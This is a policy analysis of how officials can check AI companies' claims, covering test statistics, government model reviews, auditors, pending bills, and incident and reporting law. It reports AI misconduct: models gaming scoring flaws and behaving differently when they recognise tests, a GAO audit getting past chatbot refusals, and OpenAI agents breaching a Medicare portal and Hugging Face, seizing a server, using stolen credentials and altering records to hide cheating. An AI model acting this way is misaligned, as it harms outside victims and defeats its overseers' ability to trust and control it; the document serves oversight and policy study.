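| Access | Obtain the model the company will sell or use itself | The company supplies an older, weaker or more restricted version |
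| Choice of tasks | Replace "break into a network" with exercises that have a clear end point | The exercises are easier than real work, or the model saw them in training |
| Drawing out ability | Give the model suitable software, enough computing power and several attempts | Testers in a hurry underrate the model |
| Scoring | Decide in advance what counts as success and check each run | The model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring |
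| Reporting | Publish the conditions, the number of runs and the failures | Officials hear only the best result |

Testers also have to decide whether to measure the model itself or the product, since a model can do badly on one test and well on the other. They need the safety filters off to learn what a thief could do with a stolen model, and on to learn what a customer can get out of it.

A model's chance of success depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five (1 − 0.7⁵). The 83% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, while the 30% figure matters more to a business that needs the job done every time.

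One completed attack proves that the model can carry it out under the test's conditions, but failures are much weaker evidence that it can't. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 28%, and better software might raise that rate further. Tests are therefore better at confirming that a model is powerful than that it is harmless, which is what a company would want to claim if it feared regulation.

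### Early access in the United States

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a memorandum by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues from the law firm Skadden, likens this approach to the promises to test models before release that the Biden White House obtained in 2023, and to President Trump's order of 2 June 2026.

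The 2026 order concentrates on hacking. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability and to decide how well a model must do on them to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether each model qualifies, after consulting other officials. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, with protections for its trade secrets. "Trusted partners", selected in collaboration with the government, get access next. The order says that it doesn't authorise compulsory licences or approvals.

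Secret benchmarks make it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but they prevent the public from judging whether the threshold is sensible. The benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon would fall below the threshold. Testers get at most 30 days, so a company could take part and give them only a week.

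The 60 days ran out at the start of August. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies received the draft framework for comment in July, but that no draft was public at the end of that month. The companies could therefore influence a procedure that outside experts couldn't read. Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the administration was also considering an independent regulator modelled on the American stockbrokers' self-regulatory body.

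The government reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra in 2026. That July, Altman mentioned changes OpenAI had made during government testing, which is some evidence that the testing affects products. But his remark is the company's own account, and a "change" could be anything from closing a serious security hole to rewording a refusal. OpenAI itself also announced that Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking, based on its own threshold.

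### Could a company still refuse?

Review was still legally voluntary in December 2026. The law firm Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* described the order that summer as a "voluntary vetting regime", and Congress had not replaced it with anything stricter. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, was still arguing for mandatory reviews on 17 November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

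Refusing would still have been risky, and a company that sells to agencies could have lost a lot. Levi and colleagues point out that the order contains no penalties, but that a company that stays out could find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or be chosen as a trusted partner.

The government had also shown that it could stop a model without a licensing law. Export controls that took effect on 12 June, ten days after the order, made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for 19 days. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

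CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft that the company was showing to legislators in October. The draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend a model, but would forbid every other department, agency and officer from suspending one. This clause suggests that Anthropic may not see its cooperation with the government as purely voluntary.

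Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) go further in *The strongest AI bills yet*, writing that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. This is a brief aside in a newsletter, but the June episode supports it. Review was officially voluntary but hard to refuse, at least for a company whose models worried the administration. The evidence comes mostly from one company's experience. If another leading company declined a review and released a powerful model without consequences, that would be good evidence for the opposite view.

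### Mythos and the simulated network

The private briefings in the spring of 2026 were about Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws. This is one of the few briefing claims that a government outside the United States has checked and reported on. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had the model attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten runs, and a newer version did so in six of ten.

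Ten runs leave a lot of room for luck. A common way to calculate a 95% interval for a success rate, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

| Version | Completed runs | 95% interval for the true rate | Chance of at least one success in five attempts, across that interval |
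|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% | 44% to 99% |
| Newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% | 84% to more than 99% |

The intervals overlap too much to show that the newer version is better. If the two versions were equally good and completed nine of the 20 runs between them, a gap of three or more runs would appear 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between completion rates of 30% and 60%, testers would need about 42 runs of each version. Long simulated attacks use a lot of computing power and staff time, so testers understandably stop at ten, but a company shouldn't tell a senator on this evidence that its model has "doubled" its hacking ability.

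Even if the doubling is real, it may reflect a small improvement in reliability at each step. If all 32 steps are equally hard, mistakes are independent and a single mistake ends the run, a 30% completion rate requires 96.3% reliability at each step, because 0.963³² is about 0.3. A 60% rate requires 98.4%. In real attacks, a model can notice a mistake and try again, but the calculation shows why scores on long tasks can rise suddenly after a modest gain on short ones.

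Although there were few runs, the model completed a 32-step attack in three of them, which luck can't explain, so it was capable of the attack. This makes Anthropic's warning much more credible than it was when officials had only the company's word or a live demonstration that the company had prepared.

However, the British test doesn't confirm everything Anthropic claimed. Working through a simulated network is a different task from finding unknown flaws in widely used software. Officials should also ask whether the simulation had defenders who would notice an intruder and respond. To test a model on real software, evaluators would have to count the new flaws it found, have the software's maintainers confirm them, and compare the cost of finding them with what skilled people charge for the same work.

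### One model, several results

In June 2026, METR published three different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and cautioned that its figures weren't robust. If an official hears one number for a model, that number may therefore depend on a choice about how to count.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect of such a choice can be. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a skilled person four hours. It solves 50 properly, fails 30, and gets the other 20 marked correct by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Testers could treat those 20 in three ways.

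| Treatment of the 20 disputed runs | Success rate | Implied 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50% | 4 hours |
| Leave them out | 62.5% | About 10 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70% | About 17 hours |

The last column uses METR's formula with the slope implied by its first results for Claude Opus 4.5 (β of about 0.58). Because the slope is shallow, a moderate change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. Counting the disputed runs as failures makes sense for measuring how much legitimate work the model can do. But finding 20 flaws in the scoring also takes some skill, and that might be what a security official most wants to know about.

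The software used to run a model in a test can affect the result as much as the scoring does. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, published two scores for OpenAI's Astra. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and carries out its moves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model during a long task.

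OpenAI could truthfully say that Astra scored 99.9% on the test, and a competitor could just as truthfully put the score at 62.7%. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models from different companies, because those models are all tested with the same harness. The higher figure is a better guide to what a customer could build with OpenAI's tools. In a briefing, an official should ask for both scores and be suspicious if a company compares its own score from a tailored harness with a rival's score from the standard one.

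### An audit requested by a senator

Congress can use its own audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to test models without waiting for a company or an agency to offer. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked GAO to examine the safeguards on public chatbots. MeriTalk reports that GAO investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in the spring of 2026. They chose the four using survey and web traffic data, then randomly assigned two to a scenario involving mass casualties and two to one involving economic damage.

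All four chatbots at first refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators got past these protections and obtained usable information from each one in less than 12 hours of testing. They then assembled attack plans, checked what they safely could through research and expert advice, and judged the plans largely viable. GAO didn't publish the methods or say which chatbot produced which result.

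GAO tested the products covertly, so no company could prepare a special version or assign its best staff to watch, and its investigators chose the scenarios themselves. The audit is therefore a good check on the assurance that a product's safeguards reliably stop dangerous requests. A single counterexample is enough to refute that claim, and GAO found one for each product.

The audit doesn't show how often the safeguards fail or which company's are best. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the audit included too few trials to produce statistically significant results or compare the chatbots, and that the tests captured one point in time. The report, dated 16 October, became public on 18 November, several months after the tests, and companies change their models and filters more often than that.

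It is also unclear how much the chatbots contributed to the plans. The investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience as well, and OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details came from. A trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, with a second group using only the internet, could separate what the AI added from what a determined person could find anyway. GAO's audit had no such comparison, so it is weak evidence for claims like Amodei's that AI will greatly increase the number of people able to carry out an attack.

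Committees are still likely to use the test that Senator Hassan commissioned. She was due to become chair of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in the new Congress, and she promised that one of its first hearings would cover the risks of AI to homeland security and critical infrastructure. With her own test, she can ask executives specific questions without relying on what their companies told her in private.

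### What testers don't see

GAO could test only products that anyone can use. CAISI and UK AISI can test unreleased models, but only the ones a company submits. A company may have a stronger model that it uses internally and doesn't plan to sell for months, or ever. Repeating a few tests on the public version after release is a partial safeguard. A large difference in results would suggest that the company had submitted another version or changed the model afterwards, but this wouldn't reveal a model the company never released.

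A test of a finished model does not show how the company made it. A model would get the same score on a hacking exercise even if AI had halved the time needed to develop it. Representative George Whitesides supports a bill that addresses this gap, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. According to his office, it would direct CAISI to track how AI systems research and develop later models on their own. CAISI would need data from inside the companies to do this well.

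A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. This is a problem mainly for tests of conduct, such as whether an agent stays within its limits. If a model breaks its limits in 5% of real jobs but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises four out of five tests, testers will see violations in 1% of runs, a fifth of the real rate. More runs would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. Testers can make their exercises look more like ordinary work, or examine records of the model's real use, which again requires the company's cooperation.

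An official also has to trust the people who report the result. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reports that officials at CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. An administration has good reasons to want to hear quickly about a dangerous model, and reporting to the White House doesn't prove that anyone altered a result.

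But the White House has its own interests in what the testers find. In September, Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), so alarming results could embarrass him. The administration had also been in open conflict with Anthropic, so it might welcome an alarming result about the company. A legislator who gets CAISI's results only through the White House can't easily tell whether someone has made them sound less or more alarming.

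In the first week of December, two parts of the government described the same problem differently. The NSA urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, as Hashim and colleagues report. The White House said the companies' discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Both statements can be true, because replacing cryptography takes years and has to begin well before an attack is practical. But an official who heard only one would be misled about how urgent the problem was. Testers can reduce this risk by giving the relevant committees the full result, including the conditions and failures, at the same time as the White House.

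### External auditors and embedded evaluators

Companies and the White House have agreed on another kind of outside check. In the accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September, the companies promised to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems behave as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The task force in the article's title coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies. Its members met the signatories on 3 December to set dates:

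- **By 31 December 2026** the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how they will keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.
- **By 31 January 2027** they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board review their compliance with the accord.

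The AI auditors will start work as much as a month before their clients must have minimum standards, which the clients will write themselves. A financial auditor, by contrast, checks a company's books against accounting rules that already exist. The commitments that CNA lists also include no duty to publish the auditors' findings or give them to Congress. In January, an official could ask each company who its auditor is, which models the auditor can use, and whether the auditor may speak to a committee without the company's permission.

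Another concern is who pays the auditor. Under Anthropic's October draft, companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. This would rule out a bonus for a clean report, but evaluators could still have an incentive to please a company that might hire them again. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report any imminent risk of the kinds covered by the draft. This legal duty would give them some protection from a client who wanted to delay the report.

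Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Amodei's legislative outline of 30 November proposes independent evaluators with "employee-like access". He also wants companies to assess the risks of advanced models before training them or using them internally. Evaluators with this access would see more than a visiting auditor. They could learn that a stronger model exists, compare its real use with its test results, and ask the researchers who ran an experiment how often it had failed. This could help close the gap left by tests of submitted models and help officials check claims about how much AI speeds up research.

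Access alone doesn't guarantee a useful public report. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's October assessment. A small team of evaluators also couldn't watch the tens of thousands of agents that Anthropic runs at a time, so it would have to rely heavily on the company's own monitoring tools. Gottheimer argues that outside organisations can help companies but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His criticism is strongest for tests that need classified knowledge, and weaker for questions such as whether a company reported all its results.

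### SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER

Three bills before Congress in early December 2026 would give outside testing a legal basis. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues consider them the most serious proposals so far.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
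|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who evaluates | Government staff embedded in the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What a model needs | To meet government safety standards before release | Government approval before release | No binding federal safety standard |

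The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address what current tests miss. Under the act, evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, so it couldn't avoid a test by keeping a model off the market. CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. To enforce a limit on capability growth, CAISI would have to measure that growth, and the disagreements over time horizons show how much the result could depend on the method.

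The sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), followed by a discussion draft. Apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months. In that time, time horizons would grow about sixfold if they kept doubling every seven months, or about 70-fold at the 89-day doubling time that METR has measured since 2024. Neither trend is certain to last, but under either, testers would be preparing for models very different from the ones legislators had in mind.

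Government evaluators have an advantage over private ones because they have no client to please. But they have political superiors, and the reports about CAISI's staff suggest that this could become a problem. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely instead on private organisations, which may be more independent of the White House but depend more on the industry for work. A bill could reduce both risks by having a regulator choose the evaluator, collecting fees from companies through a common fund, and sending results to Congress as well as the administration.

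Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July. It would have created an under secretary of commerce for AI security who could license the independent assessors. The commerce secretary could have restricted or suspended a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill text (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk by reference to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

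Anthropic's draft uses the same numbers as FRONTIER. The main difference is that it would have a federal judge, rather than a cabinet secretary, decide whether to stop a model. A judge would probably be slower and harder for a president to influence. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER.

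The July bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later modifications, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Officials can use computing records to check whether a model exceeds this threshold, without running a test. But the threshold will become outdated if training keeps getting more efficient. If efficiency doubles every year, the rate Amodei gave the Senate in 2023, then in two years developers could match a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today using a quarter as many, and the law would not cover the new model.

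Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November that would let stronger state laws stand, but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not formally joined the new version, so SAFE AI is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, is narrower. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models, along with information about training, safety tests and plans for release. The agency would have 30 days to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend this by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, for example because the agency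 was understaffed, the company could release the model anyway.

None of these bills is likely to become law before the current Congress ends in early January, and any that don't will have to be reintroduced in the next one. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, enough to call hearings and issue subpoenas, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If Trump vetoed a testing bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to join them.

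## Incident reports, legal duties and staff disclosures

When an AI agent breaks into someone else's computers, it leaves evidence outside the company that built it. The victim may notice, investigators may ask questions and staff may talk, so officials can find out even if no executive tells them. For two of OpenAI's incidents in the summer of 2026, enough dates are known to compare what the company knew with what its executives could have told Washington.

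### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got around the limits of an Australian government website and retrieved non-public data. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives most of the dates below. They come from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages that the government released in November after a senator asked for them.

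| What happened | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| **Event:** the agent entered the portal | 18 June in the US, early on 19 June in Australia | |
| **Company knew:** OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach | By 12 August | 55 |
| **Officials told:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
| The agency's staff found the email | 11 September | 1 |
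| The prime minister's office heard | 19 September | 8 |
| Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach | 24 September | 5 |

Nothing in these records suggests that OpenAI detected the breach before August, and it couldn't have disclosed the breach before detecting it. The 29-day delay after detection is harder to excuse. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He apologised and said OpenAI had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

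Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That counts in the company's favour, because it reported something it could probably have kept secret. But it sent the email to an address meant for security tips from the public. A minister said the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September, according to WSVN's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, an Associated Press story.

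The Australian government was also slow. Services Australia rated the breach "low" in impact, and nine days passed between the email and the call to the prime minister's office. The agency's head of information security also planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. Officials who learn of an incident may therefore have their own reasons to keep it quiet.

This case provides the closest thing to a known omission in a private meeting. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) cites a Guardian report that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, met Altman earlier in September and that Altman didn't mention the breach. This account is second-hand and doesn't establish whether Altman knew about the breach at the time.

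### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Most of the dates for the July intrusion come from OpenAI, the company responsible. In August it published a technical report that includes several warnings its staff had missed or underrated.

| Kind of date | Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 27 June | Monitoring software flagged unusual activity by agents in a hacking test, and on-call staff let the test continue |
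| Warning | 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal server, and took it offline |
| Event | 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Public notice by the victim | 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion |
| Company knew | 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| Public notice by OpenAI | 21 July | OpenAI published its first account |
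| Officials told | By 23 July | A White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had heard about it |

The last row gives the latest possible date for the briefing. CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, a Reuters story, doesn't establish when the briefing took place or who gave it. Law enforcement may have heard about the incident earlier, since unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said OpenAI noticed it only after someone had alerted the FBI.

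OpenAI went public one day after making the connection, but took 29 days to send a private email about Medicare. The Hugging Face intrusion was far more serious, which may explain part of the difference. But Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping the connection secret. A company's speed in such a case is poor evidence of what it does when nobody else knows about an incident.

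When the company "knew" also depends on whose knowledge counts. By 5 July some of OpenAI's staff knew that agents had taken over a server, but OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of incident response didn't see how significant the agents' communication with one another was. The independent review can't settle this because, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out both early warnings and the days when the company was deciding whom to tell. OpenAI did publish the warnings itself and conceded that some could have triggered an earlier response.

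In its first account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is true of an alert on 19 July about activity inside OpenAI, but many readers would have taken it to mean that OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced that attack three days before the alert.

### What OpenAI could have told Washington

Neither breach had happened when Altman visited Washington in early June. An internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission around 26 May, but there is no public evidence that Altman had heard about it.

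At the end of July, Altman was due to meet Senator Mark Warner, whose spokesperson wouldn't disclose the agenda (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*). On Thursday 30 July he was scheduled to meet White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Rozen, *OpenAI's Sam Altman to discuss AI safety tests with White House officials*). The Medicare breach had happened six weeks earlier, but OpenAI's first known record of it dates from 13 days after 30 July. Unless staff found the breach well before they recorded it, OpenAI didn't yet know about it, so Altman couldn't have been withholding it.

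Altman had other incidents to discuss. On 28 July, OpenAI disclosed on its website that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more accounts in other tests. Altman was less forthcoming the next day, when he told a reporter that "there could be" other incidents. An official who had read the disclosure could have asked him about specific accounts.

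Another question was which models were responsible. The Next Web had described the model Altman would present that week as the one that hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then said that no model it planned to release soon had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI added that agents running on another internal model had regained administrator access to one of the company's own systems on 19 July, and that this model belonged to the same family as Astra, the company's next release. Both statements can be true, because the first was about Hugging Face and the second was about OpenAI's own network. But an official who heard only the first would probably have worried less about Astra than one who heard both.

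OpenAI also gave the administration bad news voluntarily. On 7 August a White House official confirmed that the company had told the administration about its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Five days later OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach. Outsiders don't know whether it told American officials about the breach between then and 10 September.

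On 16 September OpenAI introduced a system for publishing reports of its models' misconduct. The first six reports left out the Medicare incident, although Australia had already received OpenAI's email. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* says that cases affecting outside organisations go on a track OpenAI calls the "Slow Track". A company can have good security reasons to delay publication until a victim has fixed a flaw, but it can still tell the victim at once.

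### When a false statement is a crime

Suppose an executive kept a schedule like Altman's, with senators on Wednesday and the White House on Thursday, and told both the same deliberate lie about a model's test results. The lie to the White House would carry a much greater legal risk.

The federal false-statements statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of the executive, legislative or judicial branch. It doesn't require an oath, and the usual maximum sentence is five years in prison. A statement is material if it could influence an official decision. A lie about a model's test results to White House officials who are designing a review of such models would very probably be material.

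For Congress, subsection (c) limits the crime to two kinds of matter. The first is administrative matters, such as procurement, claims for payment or documents that a law requires someone to submit. The second is any "investigation or review" conducted under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress, consistent with House or Senate rules.

An informal briefing to one member probably falls outside the statute. A prosecutor could argue that a senator's staff make up an "office of the Congress", but would still have to show that the briefing was part of an investigation or review under congressional rules. Members generally have no investigative power unless a committee gives it to them. In *United States v. Pickett* (2004), a federal appeals court threw out a Capitol Police officer's conviction over an anthrax hoax because prosecutors hadn't shown that he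 made his false statement in an investigation or review covered by the statute.

| Setting | Perjury | Section 1001 |
|---|---|---|
| One senator's office | No, because there is no oath | Probably not |
| A dinner or closed forum for members | No | Probably not |
| A private session with a committee that is reviewing the company | Only if the witness is under oath | Probably |
| A committee hearing | Only if the witness is under oath | Usually, though less clearly if the hearing is only about a bill |
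| The White House or a department | No, without an oath | Yes, if the subject is official business |

The statute can cover a private briefing. In early December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to brief three House committees privately on his company's compliance with US rules (The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*). If the committees were reviewing that compliance under their own authority, a deliberate lie in the briefing could violate the statute. A legislator who wants the same protection before an AI company's briefing can ask the committee's chair to open a review and send the questions in the committee's name.

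A witness commits perjury by making a false statement under oath about something material, without believing it to be true. Even under oath, a carefully worded answer may not be perjury. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a film producer who was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully replied that his company had had one, but didn't mention his own. The Court held that the questioner should have followed up. An executive who is asked about all of a company's code and gives a true figure for one product would have much the same defence.

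Section 1001 also covers concealing a material fact, but in *United States v. Safavian* (2008) the appeals court in Washington held that this applies only when there is a legal duty to disclose the fact. A company giving a voluntary briefing usually has no such duty, so it may describe its successes and leave out its failures, as long as what it does say is true.

People have gone to prison for lying to Congress, but a lie told in a senator's office is harder to prosecute because there is usually neither an investigation under way nor a written statement. Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to making false statements to congressional committees about a property project in Moscow. Those committees were running an investigation and had his statement in writing.

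### Securities law and Anthropic

Anthropic became a listed company in mid-November 2026, so its investors now have a legal interest in the truth of its public claims. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 forbids anyone, in connection with buying or selling securities, to make an untrue statement of material fact or leave out a fact whose absence makes a statement misleading. The rule also applies to the shares of private companies, including OpenAI, but a listed company has many more investors who might sue and must file regular reports.

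A lie told only to a senator would be hard to punish under this rule. Investors who sue usually have to show that they relied on the false statement. The Supreme Court made this easier in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) by presuming that a public statement affected the market price, but a statement that nobody outside the room heard can't have affected it. If the senator repeated the claim to reporters and the company confirmed it, the company's legal risk would be much higher.

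The law also protects forecasts more than statements of fact. Since 1995 a listed company has had considerable protection for forward-looking statements that come with meaningful warnings, though not for those made in its initial offering. An executive who gives such warnings therefore takes little legal risk in predicting that next year's model will do a month's work, but the protection does not cover an invented score for this year's model.

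Officials can use these rules without bringing a case. Anthropic had to file a registration statement before selling its shares, and an issuer can be liable for a material error in it, even an innocent one. If its executives describe a model as safe in a briefing but the filing lists serious doubts about that model, an official should rely on the filing and ask about the difference.

The listing also makes Amodei's announcement of a training delay more credible. The decision to delay is a present fact that matters to investors, so inventing it would have been much riskier than a month earlier. The listing doesn't make his stated motives more credible, because they are far harder to disprove.

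Being listed on a stock exchange may also make a company say less in private. The STOCK Act of 2012 bars members of Congress from trading on non-public information they receive through their work, so a cautious company lawyer may prefer not to give them any.

### Duties to report

Reporting laws fill some of the gap that *Safavian* leaves, because they create the duty to disclose that a voluntary briefing lacks.

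| | Executive order of October 2023 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Until President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| What companies report | Plans for very large training runs, security of the models, results of safety tests | Critical safety incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | Critical safety incidents |
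| Recipient | The Commerce Department | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's financial regulator |
| Deadline | Ongoing | 15 days for most incidents, 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, roughly every three months for internal use | 72 hours |
| False statements | Section 1001 | Civil penalty of up to $1 million | Civil penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

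The executive order came closest to providing a check on claims about unreleased models. It required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to give the Commerce Department test results, which the department could have compared with a company's briefing. The order was in force when OpenAI reportedly showed Strawberry to national security officials in the summer of 2024, though that model may have been too small to be covered. President Trump revoked the order ten days before the Deep Research session of January 2025. While it was in force, the reports went to Commerce and not to legislators, and they did not cover forecasts or how much AI was speeding up research.

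SB 53 goes further by requiring the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use only internally and to send the state a summary. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a law that applied only to released models would not have covered it. But the summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and a state emergency office may not know what a company has told a senator.

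SB 53's definition of an incident is also narrow. A critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe, which has the same threshold as in the FRONTIER bill: more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

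The Medicare breach probably doesn't meet that definition. If it did, the 15-day deadline, counted from 12 August, would have passed on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia. There is a stronger case that the Hugging Face incident meets it. OpenAI found that models had sometimes tried to alter records to hide their cheating, and the hacking test wasn't designed to provoke deception. OpenAI could still argue that this didn't raise the risk of a catastrophe. If the incident did qualify, the deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public.

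New York's shorter, 72-hour deadline would help most if it ran from the first serious warning. Counting from 5 July, when staff found the seized server, OpenAI would have had to report by 8 July, three days before agents broke into Hugging Face. But if the deadline runs from when a company concludes that a reportable incident has taken place, OpenAI could have waited until 23 July. Lawmakers who want early warning should define when a company "knows" as carefully as they define an incident. New York also largely followed California's definitions, so a breach like the one in Australia might not count in either state.

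SB 53's ban on false statements may be the most useful of these rules against a misleading briefing. It forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. On a plain reading, it covers a private conversation in a senator's office, because it isn't limited to published documents or sworn testimony. It also covers half-truths that the perjury law allows, and it applies to companies that exaggerate a danger as well as those that hide one.

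California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk from AI exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and it doesn't cover false claims on other subjects, such as how well a model does office work. To enforce it, the state's attorney general would first have to find out what an executive had said in a briefing. A company could also argue that the constitutional right to petition the government protects what it tells legislators, and a court might agree.

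Mandatory incident reporting is among the leading proposals in Congress for 2027, but members haven't agreed on which ideas to include in a bill or whether it should override state laws, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. Australia is also considering mandatory reporting, and OpenAI told the country's inquiry that it would welcome the requirement.

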